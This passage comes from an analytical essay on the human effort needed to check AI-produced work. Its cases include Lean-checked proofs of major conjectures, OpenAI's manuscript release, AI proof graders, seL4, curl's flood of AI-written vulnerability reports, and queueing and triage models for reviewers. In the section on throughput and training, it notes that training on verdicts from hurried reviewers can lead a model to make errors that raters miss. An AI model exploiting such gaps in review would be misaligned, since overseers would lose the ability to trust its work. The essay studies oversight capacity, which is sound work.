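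In a study of verification time, this would be a censored observation, because the twelve experts stopped without reaching the verdict the journal wanted. The four years are also elapsed time rather than working time, since the referees had other work to do. Their 99% was a judgement rather than a measured detection rate. They were right about the theorem, although in 2009 Hales and colleagues published a list of errors in the original proof.

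Hales had meanwhile begun rewriting the proof so that a computer could check every step. This took eleven years, from 2003 to 2014, and the resulting paper had 22 authors. The slowest part of the checking took about 5,000 processor-hours, or less than a week on 32 processors. Readers still had to confirm that the formal statement matched the Kepler conjecture, a far smaller job than refereeing the proof.

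### What a proof checker leaves to people

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write mathematical statements and proofs. Compiling a Lean proof expands it into a long chain of elementary steps. A small program called the kernel then checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by one of a few fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. So a reviewer who trusts the kernel doesn't have to read the steps, no matter who wrote the proof or how plausible it looks.

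The reviewer still has to read the formal statement, which may differ from what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example of a formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. The formal version uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, so it is false because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$.

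People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author accidentally required $n$ to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, and Lean would accept a trivial proof. Readers also need to know Lean's conventions. For natural numbers, Lean calculates 2 − 3 as 0, which could easily mislead a number theorist who had never used it.

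How much a person has to read depends on the definitions behind the statement. Experts have carefully checked those in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. But a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 further lines, according to Xena. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Reading them at Fagan's meeting rate of 150 lines an hour would take about 37 hours. Definitions of exotic groups are probably slower to check than operating-system code. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

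Buzzard considers the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the definitions are right. If they left out a real group, the theorem would be false and Axiom's system couldn't have proved it. But if the theorem states only that every finite simple group is on the list, the proof would still work with a definition that is too broad.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function $\zeta$, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. In Mathlib's version, every complex number $s$ satisfies

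$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\},\quad s \neq 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The condition $s \neq 1$ is there because Lean requires functions to have a value everywhere, even at 1, where the zeta function has none. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described this formal statement more than a year before anyone had a proof, so experts had already vetted it.

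The proof had 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Two of those files contain the whole claim, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code. Reading the whole proof at 150 lines an hour would take about 113,000 hours, or 64 working years.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker accepted the full proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and another in just over 3 minutes on 64. A third checker hit its default step limit on five files but accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Those five timeouts were censored observations, meaning they showed only that the check needed more steps than the limit allowed, and counting them as failures would have made a correct proof look wrong.

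The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two tools had confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several checkers had also accepted the proof, and they were written in different languages, which makes them less likely to share a bug. Two of them have been formally proven unable to accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. These checks matter because Lean has had a bug that could let through a false proof. The checkers worked on an exported copy that could not run any malicious code hidden in the original.

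The one-day figure is again elapsed time and does not count the hours volunteers worked. It also excludes the work of building Mathlib, without which people would have had many more definitions to read. Hardware can be an obstacle too. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

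On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the Riemann proof with about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it passed every check the following day. The last check ran six kernels and took five hours. One checker had needed about three minutes for the 17-million-line version, so the choice of checkers and hardware can affect checking time more than the length of the proof does. The new version proved identically worded theorems, so nobody had to vet the statements again.

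Understanding the proof is taking much longer than verifying it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, a thousand times the length of Hales's text. At the pace of Hales's referees, a panel would need 4,000 years to read them. Rubinstein has used AI to help write a guide in the style of ordinary number theory. The guide had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other claims but doesn't yet prove any of them.

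Torres also describes a 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis, posted on the day Alpöge released the Lean code. Readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours.

AI has also made formal proofs faster to write. Thakker (2026), in *Lean 4 Formal Proofs*, compares the 17 hours OpenAI's Lean verification of its Navier–Stokes proof took with a historical figure of 40 hours per textbook page, and calls this a 10,000-fold fall in cost. But the two figures don't give a ratio of costs, because the first is calendar time for an AI system and the second is human labour. A fair comparison would include the price of the computing and any time people spent guiding the AI.

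### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, covering 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

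About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. Roughly 400 had no code, and OpenAI withdrew less than 1% of these within a day. This is a lower limit on the share with serious errors, because nobody could have read 400 research papers carefully in that time. The manuscripts also can't be treated as independent, since one mistake led to all three withdrawals and a mistake in a widely used result could lead to many more.

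Lean code doesn't guarantee that a manuscript's main result is correct either. Xena counts around 38 cases out of 290 in which the code doesn't even state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more. A reviewer who checked only that the code compiled would accept the main theorem in these 13% of cases without any formal check.

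Little is known about how long experts need to check the manuscripts without code. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes mathematicians advising OpenAI, who called the release "the beginning, not the completion". On the mathematicians' forum Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) passes on one commentator's view that most of the papers were hard to read even for experts, and that people would need time to read, understand and fix the proofs. The same commentator mentions that someone asked Claude for a better-written version of one paper and got it. Clearer writing could cut the time needed to find an error, although a rewrite can also introduce errors or hide a gap that was visible in the original.

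Referees could easily provide useful data by recording their hours, whether they reached a verdict, and how well they knew the area beforehand. If they also refereed some manuscripts with complete Lean proofs, without seeing the code, their false alarms would be easy to count. Measuring detection rates would still require proofs with known errors.

### Marking proofs step by step

The best figures on expert labour come from shorter proofs. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve 80 recent problems from mathematics competitions. They kept 200 solutions, with 1,860 steps in total. Mathematical experts, most of them with advanced graduate education, marked every step as correct or incorrect. A step was incorrect if it contained a mistake, lacked justification or depended on an earlier mistake. The experts marked 58% of the steps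 as correct.

Marking took more than 500 hours, which works out to at least 2.5 hours per solution and 16 minutes per step. That covers an initial marking and three rounds of review. If all four passes took equally long, each took about 40 minutes per solution. The experts could refer to the official solutions, which referees of new research don't have.

These rates can be used to estimate roughly how long it would take to check OpenAI's manuscripts. Suppose a manuscript has 200 steps, each as hard to check as a step in a competition solution. Marking it to the same standard would take 54 hours, and marking 400 such manuscripts would take about 21,500 hours, or 12 working years. The number of steps is a guess, and research steps are probably harder to check, so the true figure could easily be several times higher.

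Pandit and colleagues also tested 29 AI graders against the experts' marks. They report two kinds of average of the share of correct steps a grader accepted and the share of incorrect steps it caught, and together these are enough to recover both shares:

| AI grader | Incorrect steps caught | Correct steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 97% |
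| GPT-4.1 | 14% | 98% |

The averages don't show which share is for correct steps and which is for incorrect ones, so the table assumes that every grader was better at accepting correct steps than at catching incorrect ones. Pandit and colleagues found this pattern in the weaker graders, which marked nearly every step correct.

With 42% of all steps incorrect, about 14% of the steps that GPT-5 accepted would be incorrect. For GPT-4.1 the figure is 39%, so its approval was almost uninformative. GPT-5 did better at judging whether a whole solution was correct, with an average accuracy of 90% across sound and flawed solutions. The average fell to 71% when it had to identify the first incorrect step or recognise that there was none. It sometimes rejected a flawed proof without finding the first mistake, which is enough to judge the proof but less useful for repairing it.

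All the AI graders date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better. The study uses the experts' marks as the correct answers, so an AI grader would be penalized for catching an error that every round of human review missed. The study also doesn't show how accurate one expert would be after ten minutes or an hour.

### Proving programs correct

Proof checkers also work on software. The reviewer reads a specification instead of a theorem, and it describes what the program must or must not do. A proof can show that the program meets the specification for every input the specification covers, whereas tests try only some of those inputs. Researchers use the term "verification burden" for the effort of proving a program correct divided by the effort of writing it. A program that takes one month to write and five to prove correct has a burden of 5.

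The classic example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware) with roughly 8,700 lines of code. Writing the kernel took an estimated two to four person-years, and its original proofs took about 20, so the burden was between 5 and 10. The proofs took about four hours per line, some 70 times the effort of a Fagan inspection. They ruled out every departure from the specification, as long as their assumptions about the hardware and other trusted parts held. Nearly half of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse.

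Some of the proof work has to be repeated when the kernel changes or moves to new hardware. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the seL4 proofs, announced in August that it had proved confidentiality for the kernel on AArch64, a common type of processor, meaning that an application can't get information from the kernel without authorisation. The company had completed the proof of correct function on the same type of processor in 2024 and a further security proof in 2025. A single figure for the verification effort therefore needs a date, a list of the properties proved and a type of processor.

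AI is changing how much formal verification people can do. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with the company Theorem. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs total 180 million lines.

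EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 small test programs that call the 123 libraries. Developers normally use these programs for fuzzing, which means running them on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see if anything crashes. Claude proved that each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs do not show that the libraries are free of bugs, and they apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

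Within those limits, Claude's proofs give a far stronger guarantee than testing does. A fuzzer trying a million inputs a second would need over 500,000 years to try every possible eight-byte input. But Claude's proofs don't cover functions that none of the test programs call, or wrong answers that don't cause a crash. The seL4 proofs establish a much stronger property, that the kernel does what its specification requires. Comparing seL4's 20 person-years with what one of Claude's proofs took would therefore exaggerate how much easier verification has become.

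As AI writes more of the proofs, more of the remaining work is deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that specifications and models of the program are now the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but the Lean cases support their claim. In one case they discuss, an engineer at Anthropic had Claude translate a software package into Lean and found enough bugs for 16 pull requests. A proof about such a translation can still miss errors in the original if the two differ. Anthropic and Theorem avoided this problem by proving properties of the compiled code itself.

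Reusing existing tests as specifications also leaves people less to read. If the 239 test programs average 50 lines, a person could read them all in about 80 hours at Fagan's rate. Finding what the tests miss would take longer, because the reader would have to know what each of the 123 libraries is for and how an attacker might use it.

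## Which tails matter for oversight

Proof checkers spare people from reading long proofs, but most AI-written work has no equivalent. Most of the difficulty comes from a small share of that work, the outputs that take very long to check, that only a few people can check, that contain errors no available reviewer would find however long they looked, or in which a missed error would do great harm.

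These are the tails of four different distributions, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. A large $k$ in the detection curve makes a check long. The ceiling $c$ is near zero for everyone except the few people who can check an output, and it is zero for everyone available when none of them can find an error. Harm isn't part of the curve because it depends on what people do with the output.

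### Throughput, training and disasters

An organisation that wants as many verdicts as possible should worry most about long checks and scarce reviewers, because both limit how many outputs it can review. Errors that nobody can find don't slow it down. Reviewers pass the outputs containing them at the usual speed, so the process may even look efficient.

When a developer trains an AI on reviewers' verdicts, missed errors matter more than slow checks. The developer can leave an output out of training if nobody has reached a verdict on it, although the model then gets no feedback on some of the hardest work. But if reviewers approve a wrong output, training can lead the model to make more of the kinds of error that hurried raters miss.

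The average detection rate is a poor guide to how well review prevents disasters. If 99 errors would each waste an hour and one would waste 10,000 hours, a reviewer who misses only the large one has a detection rate of 99% but leaves 10,000 hours of damage. A reviewer who catches only that error leaves 99 hours of damage, despite a detection rate of 1%. The relevant measure is the detection rate for the most harmful errors, which is hard to estimate because there are so few of them.

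### One reviewer and a long queue

If a reviewer's checking times are lognormal with a median of 30 minutes and $\sigma$ = 1.5, the mean is about 92 minutes and the 99th percentile is about 16 hours. The slowest 5% of outputs take about 44% of the total checking time, and a manager who budgeted 30 minutes per output would have about a third of the time needed. These results depend heavily on the assumed value of $\sigma$. With $\sigma$ = 1, the mean would be 49 minutes and the slowest 5% would take 26% of the time.

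The long checks also delay everything behind them. If outputs arrive at random and one reviewer handles them in order, the Pollaczek-Khinchine formula gives the average wait before a review starts:

$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times \frac{1+C^2}{2} \times m.$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, $m$ is the mean checking time, and $C$ is the standard deviation of checking times divided by their mean. For a lognormal distribution, $1 + C^2 = e^{\sigma^2}$, which is about 9.5 in this case. If the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, the average wait is 4 × 4.74 × 92 minutes, or about 29 working hours. If every check took exactly 92 minutes, $C$ would be zero and the average wait would be about 3 hours.

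A one-hour limit on each check would cut the reviewer's average time per output from 92 minutes to 33, and the wait from 29 hours to about 10 minutes. But about 32% of outputs would reach the limit without a verdict, and the reviewer would spend 58% of their working time on those. An organisation that tracked only waiting times would miss this problem.

### Reviewers in short supply

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that the capacity to verify AI's work, rather than to produce it, will limit how much the economy gains from AI. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but the cost of verification doesn't fall as fast because checking takes people's time and experience. So the gap widens between what AI can do and what people can afford to check.

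Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of reviewers to shrink. People become experts partly by doing routine work, so automating junior jobs removes the training that future reviewers need. They call this the Missing Junior Loop. Senior experts also turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that may replace them. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, reports that research cited in the Catalini paper found a fall of around 16% in employment among younger workers in AI-exposed roles.

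The first half of this argument has better support than the second. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew much faster than the number of reviewers. The employment figure measures jobs, not reviewing skill, and employers may have cut junior hiring for other reasons.

Years of experience have also been a weak predictor of how many errors a reviewer finds, in both code and peer review, so losing some years of routine work might not matter much. But everyone in those studies had learned the job by doing it, so the results don't show how well someone who hadn't learned that way would review.

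Even if the argument is right, the effect would be slow. In a field with 300 qualified reviewers who each train for ten years and then work for thirty, ten qualify and ten retire every year. If the number of new trainees halves today, the number of reviewers stays the same for ten years, because the people already in training still qualify. After twenty years there are 250 reviewers, and eventually there are 150. A shortage in the next few years would have to come from growth in the volume of work to review. Once the shortage of trainees became noticeable, replacing them would take another decade.

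As a possible remedy, Catalini and colleagues suggest using simulated cases made by AI to train people faster. This is plausible for reviewing, because trainees can get immediate feedback on planted errors, whereas mistakes in ordinary work may take years to discover. Practice seems to help with simple checks, as it did for the unaided raters in Jain and colleagues' experiments. It is unknown whether simulated practice could train someone to referee a research proof.

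The time it takes to verify a claim can also change. The proof assistant Lean has cut it from years to minutes for some claims, but only ones that someone can state formally.

### False reports at curl

The security team of curl, a free data-transfer program with roughly 30 billion installations, has little time to check the reports it receives. Anyone can report a suspected vulnerability, and with AI, writing a plausible report takes very little effort. Daniel Stenberg, the project's founder, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that three or four of the team's seven members look at each report, and each spends between 30 minutes and three hours on it. That adds up to between 1.5 and 12 person-hours per report. Some members have perhaps three hours a week for curl, so one bad report can take up all the time they have that week.

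By early July 2025, about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine. If false reports take as long as genuine ones, the team spent 30 to 240 person-hours for each real vulnerability reported, nearly all of it on false reports. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, reports Stenberg's estimate that one report in six used to be real and that the rate had fallen to one in 20 or 30.

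False vulnerability reports are slow to reject because the reviewer has to establish that the claimed error doesn't exist, which takes longer than finding a real one. Sometimes a quick check is enough. A May 2025 report described an attack on curl's handling of the HTTP/3 protocol and included fake output from a debugging tool. The output named a function that did not exist in curl. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on the report, although searching for the function's name would have taken seconds.

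Curl stopped paying for reports in January 2026. By May, better AI had replaced a flood of false reports with an even larger number of mostly useful ones, which the same few people had to handle. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg wrote that more than one report was arriving per day, twice the rate of 2025, and that he was spending almost all his days on them. A genuine report creates more work than a false one, since someone has to write a patch, trace when the flaw entered the code and publish an advisory. Twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were already waiting for the next release, a record for the project.

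### Errors nobody has found yet

Records of old mistakes give some idea of how long errors survive after review. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimated the time between the change that introduced a vulnerability and the change that fixed it in 11 open-source projects. *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* (Qu, 2026) did the same for Linux kernel bugs, most of which are not known to be security flaws. Stenberg's *more views on curl vulnerabilities* covers curl. For scientific papers, *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* (Steen, Casadevall and Fang, 2013) measured the time from publication to retraction, and *Retractions in Rheumatology* did so for a single field.

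| Source | Errors | Median survival | Mean survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | Vulnerabilities in 11 projects | 3.0 years | 4.1 years |
| *more views on curl vulnerabilities* | 167 curl vulnerabilities | about 6 years | about 8 years |
| Qu | About 124,000 kernel bugs | 0.7 years | 2.1 years |
| Steen and colleagues | 2,047 retracted papers | not given | 2.7 years |
| *Retractions in Rheumatology* | Retracted rheumatology papers | 1.5 years | not given |

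In rheumatology, 18% of retractions took more than five years. Retraction times include the journal's investigation, so somebody usually knew about the problem earlier. They also vary by publisher, with median lags ranging from weeks to years in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026).

None of these figures measures review effort. Qu describes a memory leak that stayed in the Linux kernel for 19 years. Running one particular test in a loop reproduced it in about 20 minutes, but apparently nobody had done that. How long an error survives can depend on whether anyone looks in the right place, as well as on how hard it is to find.

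The figures also leave out errors that haven't been found yet, which makes recent work look better than it is. In Qu's data, bugs introduced in 2010 survived for an average of 9.9 years and those introduced in 2022 for 0.8 years, but a 2022 bug that takes ten years to surface can't be in the data yet. Qu points this out and prefers to compare the share of bugs found within a year, which is 69% for 2022. That share has the same problem, because it is calculated only from bugs found so far.

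To see how large the distortion can be, assume that bugs always take an average of five years to surface and that the chance of discovery never changes:

| Years since the bugs were introduced | Share found so far | Mean survival of those found | Share of those found that surfaced within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45% | 1.4 years | 40% |
| 15 | 95% | 4.2 years | 19% |

Newer bugs seem to surface three times as fast, although nothing has improved, because the slower ones have not been found yet. The same effect probably explains part of the fall in retraction times that Steen and colleagues found, from 49.8 months for papers published up to 2002 to 23.8 months for later ones. They searched for retractions in May 2012, so any retraction they found of a paper published in January 2010 had taken at most 28 months. They warned that many recent papers might yet be retracted.

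Waiting longer corrects this distortion only for errors that will eventually be discovered. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the survival times of vulnerabilities roughly follow an exponential distribution, as they would if each vulnerability had the same chance of discovery every day. If a program had 600 vulnerabilities like that and another 400 that nobody would ever find, the distribution would be the same as if the 400 didn't exist.

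Whether an error can be detected depends on who or what is checking. Stenberg had used strict compiler settings, code analysers, automated testing and security audits on curl for years. Brockmeier reports that AI tools then found more than 100 bugs that all of these had missed. Some were mismatches between a comment and the code beside it, which a conventional analyser can't detect because it doesn't interpret comments. The AI tools evidently raised the share of errors that can be detected, but nobody knows how far that share still is from 100%.

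### Triage by predicted effort

The simplest remedy for a long queue is to keep quick outputs from waiting behind slow ones. In the example with the 29-hour wait, suppose the reviewer can predict which 5% of outputs will take longest, about six hours or more. The reviewer works on those only when nothing else is waiting, and switches to any quicker output that arrives. If the reviewer can't predict this, they can start every output in order and set aside any that reaches six hours.

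| Order of work | Average wait, quickest 95% | Slowest 5%, submission to verdict |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 29 hours | 43 hours |
| Predicted slow outputs last | 56 minutes | 77 hours |
| Set aside after six hours | 2.4 hours | 107 hours |

The second row assumes perfect predictions, and the calculation assumes that reviewers lose no time when they return to an interrupted check. Real predictions would be worse, but size and the number of files changed already help identify which pull requests will take long to check. Even the rule that needs no predictions achieves most of what the manager wants.

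Triage by effort improves throughput but doesn't reduce the total work. The slow outputs take just as long to check and now wait longer, which is dangerous if they also have the highest stakes. Triage also doesn't help with errors that the reviewer can't find.

An organisation can sort by risk instead. Qu built a model that flags kernel changes likely to introduce a bug. It flagged 92.2% of the 2024 changes that had introduced bugs and 1.2% of the others. Qu reports that 98.7% of flagged changes were faulty, which implies that about half of all changes in the test were faulty. If only 5% of ordinary changes introduce a bug, about 80% of the flagged ones would be faulty, which is still useful. But the model was trained on bugs that people had found, and the test counts a change with an undiscovered bug as safe. The model may therefore direct reviewers away from the changes whose errors are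 hardest to notice.

### Random deep audits

In a random audit, reviewers spend far more time than usual on a small sample of outputs. Because the sample is random, the results apply to all outputs, including those that look harmless. Audits are therefore good for estimating how many errors ordinary review misses, although showing that an error rate is very low takes hundreds or thousands of audited outputs with no errors found.

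Long audits are also useful for training. In the earlier example, raters with ten minutes per output missed most of the errors that take an average of an hour to find. Auditors with three hours would catch 95% of such errors, so a model trained only on their verdicts would gain little by replacing errors that are quick to find with ones that are slow to find. But each verdict takes 18 times as long, so the same budget buys one eighteenth as many.

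Random audits are a weak defence against rare disasters. If one output in 10,000 would cause a disaster, 1,000 random audits have less than a 10% chance of including such an output. Auditing the outputs with the highest stakes improves those odds, provided someone can tell which those are.

Auditors also can't report flaws they don't see. Curl fixed 24 vulnerabilities in 2016, a record at the time, partly because of a security audit. In 2026 Stenberg announced the discovery of a flaw that had been in the code for 24.97 years, so it was there during the 2016 audit, although the auditors may not have examined that part of the code.

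### Splitting work into parts

Dividing a 16-hour check among several reviewers saves no labour, but it keeps the output from holding up the queue for two days. It can also save scarce experts' time, because less specialised reviewers can check the routine parts.

However, some errors are visible only to someone who has read two distant passages, such as a definition on page 3 and its misuse on page 90. If ten reviewers each read a tenth of the document, and the two passages fall at random, the same person gets both only 10% of the time. Splitting the document can therefore cause the group to miss an error that one patient reviewer reading all of it would have found.

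False alarms add up as well. If a reviewer wrongly objects to 2% of sound parts, a correct output with 50 parts has a 64% chance of at least one objection. Someone then has to examine the objections, often the expert whose time splitting the output was supposed to save.

### Filtering out wrong candidates with AI

Nie and colleagues designed a filter, OSVerify, to deal with both problems. An AI model looks for errors in a whole solution, then in each of two parts, then in up to four smaller ones. It always has the full solution available, so it can detect conflicts between passages. A second step checks separately whether each proposed error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. Checking a specific objection proved much easier than judging a whole solution. On research-level problems, the same model scored 0.90 at checking objections and 0.68 at judging whole solutions, on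 a scale where 0.5 is chance.

Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with asking the model to judge the whole solution repeatedly and counting the votes. The table gives the share of invalid solutions that each method rejected while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones. The last column is for a version with extra training in the second step.

| Problems | Voting | OSVerify | With training |
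|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| Research-level | 36% | 58% | 62% |

On average, experts would have 46% fewer invalid solutions to review than with voting, and 57% fewer with the trained version. The reductions are smallest, at 34% and 41%, on the research-level problems, for which experts are scarcest.

What this saves depends on how rare valid solutions are. If a share $p$ of candidates is valid, and the filter rejects a share $r$ of the invalid ones and $f$ of the valid ones, experts have to review

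$$1 + \frac{(1-p)(1-r)}{p(1-f)}$$

candidates for every valid one they receive. Suppose 2% of candidates are valid. Without a filter, experts review 50 for each valid one. On the research-level figures, they review 34 with voting, 23 with OSVerify and 20 with the trained version. That is a large saving, but 19 of every 20 candidates that reach an expert are still wrong.

The saving could be smaller in practice for two reasons. Nie and colleagues chose the cut-off for rejection on the same problems they used for the test, so a cut-off set in advance might reject too many valid solutions or too few invalid ones. The invalid solutions that survive are also those whose errors the AI couldn't identify, so experts may need longer to check each one. On the other hand, the researchers used weak models to imitate problems that are beyond the AI's ability.

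With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it, and experts confirmed them. The preprints' main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected. OSVerify also caught a mistake in a number theory paper that human readers and 12 rounds of review by other AI systems had missed. Such a filter can therefore save experts time and find some errors that other reviewers miss, but it can't show how many errors remain in the work it passes.

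Filtering also doesn't reduce the volume of valid work. It would have helped curl a lot in 2025, when about 95% of reports were false, but much less in 2026.

### Refusing what nobody has verified

One reply is that a long tail does no harm if people can refuse whatever they haven't verified. An organisation could allow an hour to verify each output, use those that pass and discard the rest.

Discarding outputs that take too long to check is reasonable when checks are long and reviewers are scarce, but it loses some of the outputs' value. In the worked example, a one-hour limit discards 32% of outputs, which is also 32% of the value if every output is equally valuable. If value is proportional to checking time, the loss is 85%, because outputs that need more than an hour account for 85% of the total checking time. The second assumption may be closer to the truth in research, where a proof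 of a famous conjecture is worth more than a routine lemma and takes longer to check. Nie and colleagues limit wrongful rejections for this reason.

A policy of refusal also changes what AI systems produce. If developers treat an unfinished review as a rejection during training, they reward the model for work that people can check quickly. The model could learn to write clearer arguments and provide better citations, but it could also learn to avoid difficult problems.

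Refusing an output is safe only when doing without it is safe. In July 2026, curl accepted no vulnerability reports, except from customers with support contracts, so its maintainers could rest. The flaws stayed in the software. In September, a researcher reported one that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. If that report had arrived on 1 July, the team would not have looked at it until August.

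Catalini and colleagues predict that firms will find it profitable to use AI work they can't afford to check, because they keep the gains while others bear much of the harm. A firm that refuses such work also loses business to competitors that use it, unless the law makes every firm pay for the damage it causes.

Reviewers can't refuse an output over an error they don't see, so they approve it within the hour, as they would sound work. To guard against such errors, the organisation would have to base refusal on the stakes instead, and keep AI out of any decision where an undetected mistake would be intolerable, even when every reviewer has approved the work.
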